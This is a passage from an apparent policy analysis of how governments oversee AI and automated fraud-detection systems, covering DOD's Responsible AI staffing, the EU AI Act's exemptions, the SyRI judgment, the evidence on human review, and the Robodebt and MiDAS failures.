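By the same month, the CDAO division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A 2023 memo had authorized the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on GAO's review. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was being restructured.

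That is one filled post for every 126 reported use cases, and even a full staff would have about 38 each. But DOD leaves most of the work on individual systems to the services and agencies that use them, so those systems may have been tested despite the vacancies. The division's job also included speeding up adoption, so more staff might not have meant more scrutiny.

The services and agencies are meant to share problems and solutions through a council that DOD set up in 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that period that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and had trouble learning what others were doing. CDAO officials said other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to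 manage AI risks. That work therefore included another kind of AI oversight as well as building AI tools. The council still has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in mid-2025 about one AI use case each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Four had not identified any operational risks, and four said that no requirements for their system matched DOD's Responsible AI principles, but nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. GAO noted that the ten selected cases cannot represent the whole department. By April 2026, about four years after DOD published the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished.

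DOD's leaders have meanwhile put more emphasis on speed. In August 2025 they moved the CDAO down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary's memo presented this as a way to drive adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that puts speed first and calls for an "AI first" military. Its approach to Responsible AI requires using models without supplier restrictions that could limit lawful military uses.

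The council had resumed meeting five months before the strategy, so the strategy cannot explain why the meetings had stopped. The strategy may make the vacant posts harder to fill, but it also requires DOD to measure how new AI affects its missions, which could reveal systems that do not work.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. DOD agreed with both recommendations in an email, but neither has a completion date. DOD's record on similar advice suggests that it may do little to act on them. GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. DOD partly agreed and said in August 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but that it needed more money to finish. A year later, it had given GAO no update. In the October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider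 directing DOD to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

### What suppliers keep private

An agency that buys its AI may not be able to see how it works. Bot Mutiny reported that, in GAO's survey, the Air Force said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. A supplier may treat its training data and code as trade secrets because a competitor could use them to build a rival product. That is a fair concern, but the secrecy can leave the agency relying on the supplier's own account of how well the model works.

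Trade secrecy blocks fewer tests than one might expect, however:

| What an examiner wants to know | What the supplier has to provide |
|---|---|
| How often flags are correct | Nothing, if the agency records the outcomes |
| How much fraud the model misses | Nothing, if the agency can investigate unflagged cases |
| Whether a software update changed the results | The date and contents of each update |
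| Whether the training data were biased | The data or a detailed description of them |
| Whether someone else could reproduce the model | Its code, data and settings |

An agency can therefore find out, without seeing inside a model, that it wrongly flags too many older people. The agency may still need the supplier's help to find out why and to fix the problem.

The contract largely determines what the supplier hands over. Once the agency has signed, the supplier has little reason to offer anything more. GAO found in another review that DOD and three other federal agencies had no policy requiring staff to collect lessons learned from buying AI. As a result, they were missing chances to learn which contract terms to use, such as those on data rights or testing.

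Brazil's Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, has tried to settle some of this in advance. Under rules it adopted in December 2026, the CGU owns any AI application that an outside company develops with it unless a legal agreement provides otherwise, according to Queiroz (2026), in *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas*. But the owner of a commercial model inside the application keeps its rights to the model. The CGU could own a fraud-detection application and still not know what data the underlying model was trained on. The rules call for data to be traceable "whenever possible", but it may rarely be possible with a commercial model.

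The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, has suggested that regulators may have a role in giving auditors a right to the access they need. It also suggested that regulators could make sure someone acts when an audit finds harm.

### The argument for using AI first

If agencies lack the skills to examine AI, one answer is to let them use it and learn. The argument goes roughly like this:

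1. Examining AI takes practical skill.
2. People gain that skill by using AI.
3. Only automated tools can supervise fast automated systems.
4. Overseers should therefore use AI before they scrutinize it.

If this is right, an overseer that uses AI it has not fully examined may just be at an early stage of learning to examine it.

Overseers often make parts of this argument. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report on AI in finance calls on regulators to adopt AI agents. The INTOSAI Journal reported that Kenya's Auditor General, Nancy Gathungu, told a world congress of audit offices that institutions can start small, learn and expand. Her office is piloting a tool that reviews financial statements from more than 9,000 public bodies and takes three to five seconds for tasks that used to take between half an hour and several days. The tool's speed doesn't show how many errors it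 misses.

In a survey of more than 60 audit offices presented at the same congress, 90 percent were planning to use AI in their audits. In its *Guia de Uso de Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Tribunal de Contas*, Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União (TCU), tells staff that it aims to be a pioneer in adopting AI while keeping data secure.

### How much skill an examination takes

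A guide to auditing machine learning gives a good idea of the skills involved. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote it, and a more recent account in the INTOSAI Journal also names Brazil. The guide lists questions for auditors to ask about a model, including questions about the project's purpose, the data, how developers built the model and whether it is fair.

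The guide warns that developers tend to improve a model's performance scores and neglect fairness, transparency and the law. The officials who will use the model may also fail to explain what they need. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, an article by a director at the UK's National Audit Office, says that an agency without its own experts may take on a supplier's model without knowing how to maintain it or keep it lawful. It also says that auditors need to understand the main principles of machine learning, common programming languages, suitable software tools and the basics of cloud computing.

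Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, was more relaxed about this. He says in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditing AI does "not necessarily" take highly specialized knowledge, because much of it resembles auditing any other project. An auditor can ask whether the agency had a clear goal, who will maintain the model after the consultants leave, and whether the developers tested the model on the same data they used to build it. But this depends on the agency having good documentation and staff who understand the model, and many of the agencies described earlier lacked the documentation.

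The two views are fairly compatible. Someone who wants to rebuild a model, or compare it with alternatives, needs to know how machine learning works. But TIGTA's auditors did not need to build a model to notice that the IRS had no testing records. The random check of unflagged cases described earlier needs a statistician and some experienced fraud investigators, most of whom need no knowledge of AI. So the first premise is true of some parts of an examination, but an agency can start on the other parts now.

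### What people learn from using AI

How much users learn depends on what they do with AI. An auditor who summarizes board minutes with a chatbot may learn that it sometimes makes things up, but not how a fraud model's threshold affects honest people. People who build a fraud model learn much more, because they have to choose past cases, label them and decide how many false positives to accept. If an agency buys the model, the supplier's staff learn most of this instead.

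The polls of internal auditors described earlier found widespread use of AI but little confidence in auditing it, though they don't show how much the users had learned. The four US agencies that did not require staff to collect lessons learned are a better counterexample, because they had experience buying AI but no reliable way to pass that experience on.

Using AI can also take people away from examining it. Fewer than 1 percent of graduates specializing in AI in the United States choose government over universities or companies, according to Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*. If an agency has five data scientists and they spend all their time building AI tools, nobody is left to test those tools. The data scientists have the skill to test their own tools, but they wouldn't be independent.

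Even at best, using AI mainly builds the third link in the chain. It may help a little with the second if staff learn what to ask for in the next contract. But a unit that uses AI every day can still not know what AI other units are using, and its experience doesn't give it the authority to stop their systems.

### Audit offices that started early

Brazil's audit court (TCU) is a good test because it started using AI early. Hildebrand (2021), a student thesis, describes AI and data-mining projects that the court developed over the previous five years. The court reports that it has since built tools including ChatTCU, a generative AI assistant, and has shared the assistant's source code with other institutions.

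The court later examined government AI. In 2021 it gathered information from 263 federal organizations and found that 28 percent were already using AI, according to the TCU's *Utilização de Inteligência Artificial na Administração Pública Federal*. In 2022 it ordered its staff to develop, validate and apply their own method for auditing AI, and to assess periodically how well federal bodies were using it. This is the order of events to expect if the argument for using AI first is correct.

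But the court's stated reason was the growing use of AI in government, not what it had learned from its own tools. An office that had never used AI could have made the same decision after seeing the survey. The survey also found that the main obstacle to adopting AI was a shortage of staff who understood it, so staff needed some skill before they started using AI, though they also gained skill by using it.

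The court later studied proposed AI laws and risks to the national AI strategy, rather than individual systems (TCU, 2024). More recently, it audited the automatic granting of social security benefits and found that it had only partly achieved goals such as shorter queues, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS*. This audit came closer to examining a working system, although the automation may use fixed rules instead of AI. In November 2026 the court was still bringing together all three branches of government to agree on rules for AI, at an event where it also planned to present new oversight tools, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026).

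Brazil's CGU, by contrast, published an audit in late November 2026 that found weak and fragmented rules on AI across federal bodies, according to *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026). About ten days later, it adopted binding rules for its own AI. It must have been drafting them before it published the audit, so it may have learned from examining other bodies what it needed to fix in its own use of AI. Still, some of its systems were running before the rules existed, and it gave these 180 days to comply.

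The Dutch audit office had audited nine government algorithms by 2022. The guide it wrote with the other European offices drew on their audits of ordinary software, pilot projects and audits involving AI, and published research, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The offices therefore had some practical experience, but they did not list heavy use of AI in their own audits as a source. The UK's National Audit Office was not finding many machine learning models in government decisions when it announced the guide.

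GAO also published a framework for AI accountability in 2021, about five years before its current strategy for using AI, which dates from August 2026. *GAO Develops Framework to Guide AI Accountability* (Martin, 2021) says the framework drew on experts from government, industry and nonprofits. GAO plans to review the strategy at least once a year (GAO, 2026). The dates are only weak evidence about which came first, because GAO may have been using AI long before it wrote the strategy. But GAO got much of the expertise for its framework by asking people who already had it.

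These examples suggest that an overseer needs some hands-on experience, but not that it has to use AI widely first. It can get that experience by hiring data scientists, running pilots or working with other offices. A better test would compare many offices by when they first used AI on a real audit, when they first audited someone else's AI, and how many specialists they had at the time.

### Whether fast systems need automated supervisors

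People cannot check every decision when a system makes millions a day, but they can estimate how often it is wrong by checking a random sample. The sample size they need hardly depends on whether the system has made one million decisions or one billion. If about 5 percent of decisions are wrong, a sample of roughly 1,825 will usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true error rate. At half an hour each, the checks would take about 910 hours, or around six months of work for one person.

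Sampling works less well for rare errors. If one decision in 100,000 is disastrous, a sample of 1,825 will almost certainly contain none. Sampling is also too slow when a system can do serious harm within minutes, as a faulty trading program can. The argument that people need automated help is correct in those cases.

That help does not have to be AI. A simple rule could pause a fraud model that flags twice as many people as usual, and a trading firm can set a fixed limit on losses. AI would be more useful where the signs of trouble are hard to write as rules, such as when bidders secretly fix the price of a contract. An overseer that uses AI for this then has another system to examine.

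### Learning without using AI on real cases

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because "using AI" can mean trying it out or relying on it. An audit office can run a new tool on accounts its staff have already audited by hand and learn how many errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises, without anyone acting on its results. The IRS's pilot of its model for selecting tax returns, described earlier, also revealed a problem before the agency relied on the model.

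Overseers will learn some things about a tool only after they start using it for real, because new cases may differ from those in a pilot and staff may behave differently when the results count. That is a good reason to start with a small number of cases and keep checking, which is close to what Gathungu recommended.

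## Exemptions, secrecy and labels that keep systems unexamined

An agency with skilled staff and good records may still have no duty to examine a system, or may be able to keep others from examining it. Lawmakers have exempted some kinds of fraud detection from AI rules, and agencies keep many details secret for fear of helping fraudsters. An agency's description of a system as low-risk, or as an aid to a human decision, can also reduce what the law requires.

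### Fraud detection in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024), the European Union's main law on AI, regulates the systems it classes as high-risk more strictly than any others it permits. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy and document how the systems work. Annex III lists many of these systems by purpose. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except for AI "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A bank therefore uses a high-risk system if it refuses a loan because AI gave the applicant a poor credit score, but not if it refuses the loan because AI flagged the applicant as a likely fraudster.

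*Recital 58* in the EU AI Act's preamble describes a narrower exception, for systems "provided for by Union law" to detect fraud in financial services. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so a bank whose tool is not provided for by EU law could still try to rely on the annex's broader wording.

A bank probably cannot avoid the rules for high-risk systems by adding a fraud check to its credit-scoring system. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose.

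Lawmakers exempted only some AI oversight tools. Annex III's high-risk list includes AI that employers use to monitor workers' behavior, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on AI that detects prohibited behavior by students. So a university's tool for catching exam cheats can be high-risk even though a bank's tool for catching fraudulent customers is not.

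The exception for financial fraud belongs to the point on credit scoring, so it does not cover benefit fraud. Point 5(a) makes AI high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less clear how this applies to a model that only picks out claims for a caseworker to check. The European Commission gives the example of a health screening system that identifies people who need preventive care without determining their eligibility. It places that system outside point 5(a), provided the authority meets conditions on how it uses the results. An agency might argue that its fraud model likewise only identifies claims, though that would be harder to argue if a flag also held up payment.

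Tax authorities have a clearer exemption. Under recital 59 of the EU AI Act, AI they use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A European tax authority could probably use models like the IRS's to choose taxpayers for ordinary civil audits without taking on the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

Those duties do not yet apply to the systems in Annex III. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

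Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030, but older private systems have no deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary, lists 2030 as a new deadline, but it was in the original Act. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was already worried about that deadline in its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024).

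A public body that starts using a benefits model in November 2027 could therefore run it for about two years and nine months before these duties applied. Redesigning the model would make the duties apply sooner, which gives the body a reason to put off a major repair. Data protection and human rights law still apply during that time.

### What US agencies can leave off their lists

US agencies list their AI each year under instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) excludes AI in national security systems and intelligence agencies. It also excludes basic and applied research, unless the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, the agency is developing it for its own use, or the agency has agreed to deploy it.

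Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as transcribing meetings, in bulk unless a particular use is high-impact. One of the 20 is managing security controls for information systems. Some agencies might put software that monitors their own staff for suspicious behavior in this category, and the public would then learn only that those agencies use AI for security.

An agency can also report a system to OMB but leave it off the public list if publication would conflict with the law, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. One of these exemptions protects law enforcement techniques if disclosing them could help people break the law. The agency is supposed to remove only the sensitive details and publish the rest. It may not withhold a system to hide inefficiency, illegality or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. The public can hardly tell whether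 an agency has followed these rules, because it cannot see the withheld entries.

According to GAO, of the 65 IRS use cases that were not for publication in June 2025, the IRS had marked 46 as sensitive, 10 as research projects and 9 as both, so calling all 65 secret enforcement systems would be wrong.

The IRS had marked the other 61 as publishable, but only 25 of them appeared among the individual systems in the Treasury's January 2026 inventory. Officials told GAO that the Treasury, or the units responsible for the systems, had asked to withhold some of them. Others may have been cancelled or moved to the bulk list. The January inventory reportedly contained 61 IRS entries, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's count of 25 unless most were new or reworked since June.

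Missing entries at other agencies are also hard to interpret. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, was in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not its 2024 one. The FBI may have stopped using it, or the department may have withheld the entry. OMB's 2025 rules require agencies to list a discontinued system as retired for one more year, which should make the two cases easier to tell apart.

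Secrecy can also hide a system from the agency's own AI office. The IRS's criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left tools out of the internal inventory because listing them would reveal information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested describing the tools in general terms in the main inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed one for sensitive systems.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

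Agencies often defend secrecy by arguing that fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. This is a good argument for keeping some details secret. If a model flags claimants whose savings rose by more than £5,000 in a year, a fraudster who knows the threshold can keep the rise to £4,900. The exact inputs, weights and threshold are useful to someone who can change what the model measures.

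Most of what an examiner would want to publish would not help fraudsters much. Knowing that three flags in four are wrong does not tell anyone how to avoid a flag. Some test results could help them, such as a finding that the model misses nine in ten claims from false addresses. A gang inventing identities might even use the ratios DWP has published to choose ages that the model rarely refers. An agency could publish the model's overall precision and broad results for different groups, and share the results for each type of fraud only with auditors.

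Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues modeled it as a game in which a designer announces a rule and people then change their behavior if the benefit is worth the effort. Under certain assumptions about how hard it is to change, a designer who plans for this can produce a rule that works well even though everyone knows it. A fraud unit, for example, might rely more on information that is hard to fake, such as an employer's payroll records, and less on what claimants report about themselves.

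Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) by offering people money based on how an algorithm interpreted their phone use. People who learned how the algorithm worked changed their behavior to earn more. But an algorithm designed to withstand such manipulation did better than a standard one once the rules were public.

Secrecy can cause errors too. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme, Nair and colleagues showed that a secret rule can classify people less accurately than a public one, because people act on mistaken guesses about the rule.

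These studies did not test a working fraud-detection model, and professional fraudsters may behave differently from people earning small rewards on their phones. A gang can submit many claims and see which ones succeed, so it may learn a rule that the agency never published. Secrecy probably protects better against first-time fraudsters than against gangs.

The random checks described earlier, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also recommends considering, limit how much knowing the model helps someone evade detection. If an agency checks 1 percent of unflagged claims at random, someone who files one false claim that the model doesn't flag has a 99 percent chance of avoiding a check. If a gang files 200 such claims, the agency has an 87 percent chance of checking at least one.

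### Why secrecy need not extend to auditors

The risk that fraudsters will learn about a model is a poor reason to withhold it from an auditor. Audit offices and inspectors general already handle tax records and criminal files. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but the agency's developers and contractors already know how the model works.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed a method for checking secret systems. An agency would publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record of its rule that it could not later change undetected. It could then prove that it had applied that rule in a particular case without revealing the rule to the public. This would show that the agency had applied the same rule to everyone, but someone would still have to test whether the rule was accurate or fair.

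Under the EU AI Act's *Article 49 Registration*, providers of high-risk AI for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. These providers do not have to include the short description of a system's data and logic that providers of other high-risk systems must supply. The authorities will therefore be able to learn that a system exists and what it is for, but will have to request more information before they can examine it. An audit office outside this group would need its own legal powers.

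### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government took secrecy further in a case about SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labor law. SyRI combined 17 broad categories of personal data from several public bodies. It gave people points for each risk indicator, and more points for less likely ones. If someone's total passed a cut-off, analysts checked for errors before deciding whether to issue a risk report. Officials did not have to tell people about reports on them. The government had used SyRI only in neighborhoods it considered problem districts.

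When civil rights groups sued, the government said that SyRI used a simple decision tree, but it would not reveal the model or the indicators to the public or the judges because citizens could then adjust their conduct. The Hague District Court (2020) therefore could not check the government's description or how officials had validated the indicators.

Lawmakers and the government had already disclosed some example indicators, including a bank balance that grew very quickly in a year and a person with several garages who registered multiple vehicles in a short time. A fraudster could have guessed these and would have found the exact points and cut-off much more useful. The judges could also have examined the model in confidence if Dutch procedure had allowed it.

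The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was important and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. Its main objections included that the model could not be verified and that the system involved a large amount of data. No independent third party had to review a project before it began, and the group that advised on projects consisted of bodies with their own interest in catching fraud.

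The Hague District Court said that without insight into the model, the law needed further safeguards to compensate, but it did not require the government to publish everything. This suggests the government might have been able to keep the model from the public if an independent examiner had tested it, although the court did not say which safeguards would have been enough.

The judgment is not evidence that SyRI worked badly. The court reviewed the legislation and did not find that SyRI had discriminated or wrongly flagged any particular person. It said there was a risk of bias, for example against people with a lower income or an immigrant background, and that it could not tell whether the safeguards addressed it. It also did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective.

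### How labels reduce duties

The Netherlands Court of Audit found that government organizations have an incentive to classify their AI as low-risk, because high-risk systems will have to meet additional conditions. The organizations it surveyed had labeled most of their systems "minimal risk". Those labels could well be correct, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal processes. The auditors warned that such systems could still violate privacy or put people at an unfair disadvantage. Someone independent would have to reclassify a sample of the systems to find out how often the incentive leads to wrong labels.

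EU law lets providers themselves declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. But they cannot do this for systems that profile individuals, meaning systems that use personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. Most models that score people for fraud would do this kind of profiling.

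The EU AI Act's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) still requires providers that make such a declaration to register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, but according to Cooley, the Parliament and Council kept it. They did simplify the form, so a provider must name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarize its reasons in the database. The provider must document its assessment, which national authorities can request, but the public can't see the reasoning.

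An agency can also avoid rules on AI by saying that a system is not AI. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counts some simple algorithms that do not learn as AI, along with systems that only make recommendations, but it excludes traditional software whose rules people have fully determined. Such software can still send thousands of innocent people for investigation, so an agency needs to test it whether or not it is called AI.

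In the SyRI case, the parties argued over whether the system used "big data". The court decided that this made no difference, and considered how much data officials could use and how a risk report affected people. These factors are a more reliable basis than a label for deciding what to examine, because renaming a system does not reduce its effects.

A label can also become outdated, as it did when other IRS units began using the agency's research-audit model for ordinary audits. Under OMB's current rules, the research exclusion does not cover AI that significantly influences decisions about individuals, but someone has to notice that a system's use has changed for the exclusion to be lifted in practice.

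Calling a system a "tool" that helps a person decide can have a legal effect too. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person to the process may take a system outside that restriction. The EU's Court of Justice limited this route in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agency that uses human reviewers to stay outside the restriction may therefore need to know how much they rely on the system.

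### Whether human review makes testing unnecessary

Agencies often point out that a person makes the final decision. This is true of most of the IRS's AI for compliance and fraud, but GAO found two exceptions. One system pauses a refund when it detects possible identity theft, and an employee reviews the case afterwards. The other determines whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft.

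Even good reviewers leave many errors uncorrected. Suppose caseworkers review the 65,000 flags from the invented model described earlier, and they clear 80 percent of the honest claimants and confirm 90 percent of the frauds. They would refuse 9,800 honest people and 14,400 fraudsters, so about four refusals in ten would be wrong. The agency would also have to test its caseworkers to know they were this accurate.

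In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can also make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift responsibility to the staff who use it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works.

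In a 2025 study, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight of AI in lending and hiring. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made simulated decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. If fraud reviewers behaved the same way, they would pass on a model's bias.

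However, people do not always trust a computer more than a person. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, which was run with civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that scandal, tax officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud, and the researchers suggested that it had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

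The effect of human review also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

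An agency that looks only at how reviewers perform on average can also miss the ones worth learning from. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on releasing defendants before trial. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better.

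Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm gives them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff could also see the call details and the family's records, which may have helped them notice the errors.

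Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If staff had always followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation would have been 20 percent. Staff decisions reduced it to 9 percent. This shows that staff were not just approving the algorithm's recommendations, though a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better.

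The Allegheny staff had information the algorithm lacked and were free to disagree with it. A caseworker who sees only a flag and has a few minutes to decide may do much worse. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that agencies should use pilots and audits to study how fraud examiners respond to AI, as well as whether the model is accurate. An agency could compare decisions on flagged and control cases. It could also add some deliberately wrong flags and count how many the examiners catch before anyone acts on them.

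## What has forced scrutiny and what it changed

Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are well-known cases in which agencies relied on a system and did not examine it until outsiders forced them to. In all three, the government wrongly accused large numbers of people and continued long after someone working for it had pointed out a serious problem.

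| | Robodebt (Australia) | MiDAS (Michigan) | Childcare benefits (Netherlands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2015 | October 2013 | 2013, for the risk model |
| First known internal warning | November 2014 | May 2014 | March 2017 |
| First outside examination | Early 2017, by the ombudsman | April 2014, by a judge in a single case | August 2017, by the ombudsman |
| End | November 2019 | August 2015, for automatic fraud findings | October 2019 for the strict repayment policy, 2020 for the model |
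| Method | Fixed rule | Fixed rules | Machine learning, alongside staff investigations |
| Cost so far | Over A$2.4 billion | About $41 million in refunds and a settlement | €6.9 billion |

The time from the first known warning to the end was five years in Australia, fifteen months in Michigan and about two and a half years in the Netherlands. Earlier warnings may have gone unrecorded, so the true delays could be longer.

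### Robodebt and its averages

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid benefits in Australia. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme often took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so this person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, even if they reported their income correctly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that began in 2022, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

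Finding this fault did not require a data scientist. The legal journal LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", and the government launched the scheme the next year. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian banking regulator APRA's summary of the inquiry's report, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

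Robodebt's error rate can't be compared with Michigan's, because a debt based only on income averaging had no proper legal basis, even if the amount was right.

The Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 of them, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. Two months later, the company that had funded the class action went to an appeals court over its payout. The government planned to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, AAP News reported.

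### How MiDAS decided that people were frauds

Robodebt calculated debts, but the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) also decided whether people had committed fraud. A federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). When MiDAS found a discrepancy between employers' wage records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Its programming could not establish what a person had intended, but it recorded a finding of intentional fraud if the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional.

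The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, received a bill for $34,475, of which only $7,095 was for benefits.

The judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed "logic trees" that the agency had supplied. It may also have shared Robodebt's central fault. In an earlier ruling, reproduced on vLex, the court recounted the claim that MiDAS averaged income over a quarter and assigned the average to each week.

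MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a claimant who faxed the agency a form that could have helped him, but the fax went into a filing system that MiDAS could not read. A judge later reversed the fraud finding. In May 2014, a contractor's report warned that documents supporting cases from the old computer system were often no longer available.

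Before the launch, the same contractor, CSG, had suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. The agency automated the decisions anyway. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

The agency adopted the system partly for financial reasons. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) notes that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around the same time, the state's Auditor General found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The audit therefore helped create the pressure to automate. An auditor who counts missed fraud but not false accusations can push an agency towards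 a system that falsely accuses more people.

### What Michigan found when it checked every case

The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93 percent, comes from an early review of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing the rest in August 2017, and the figures in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) are better evidence. The last column is calculated from the agency's rounded percentages.

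| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals. Altogether the fraud allegations covered 49,910 people.

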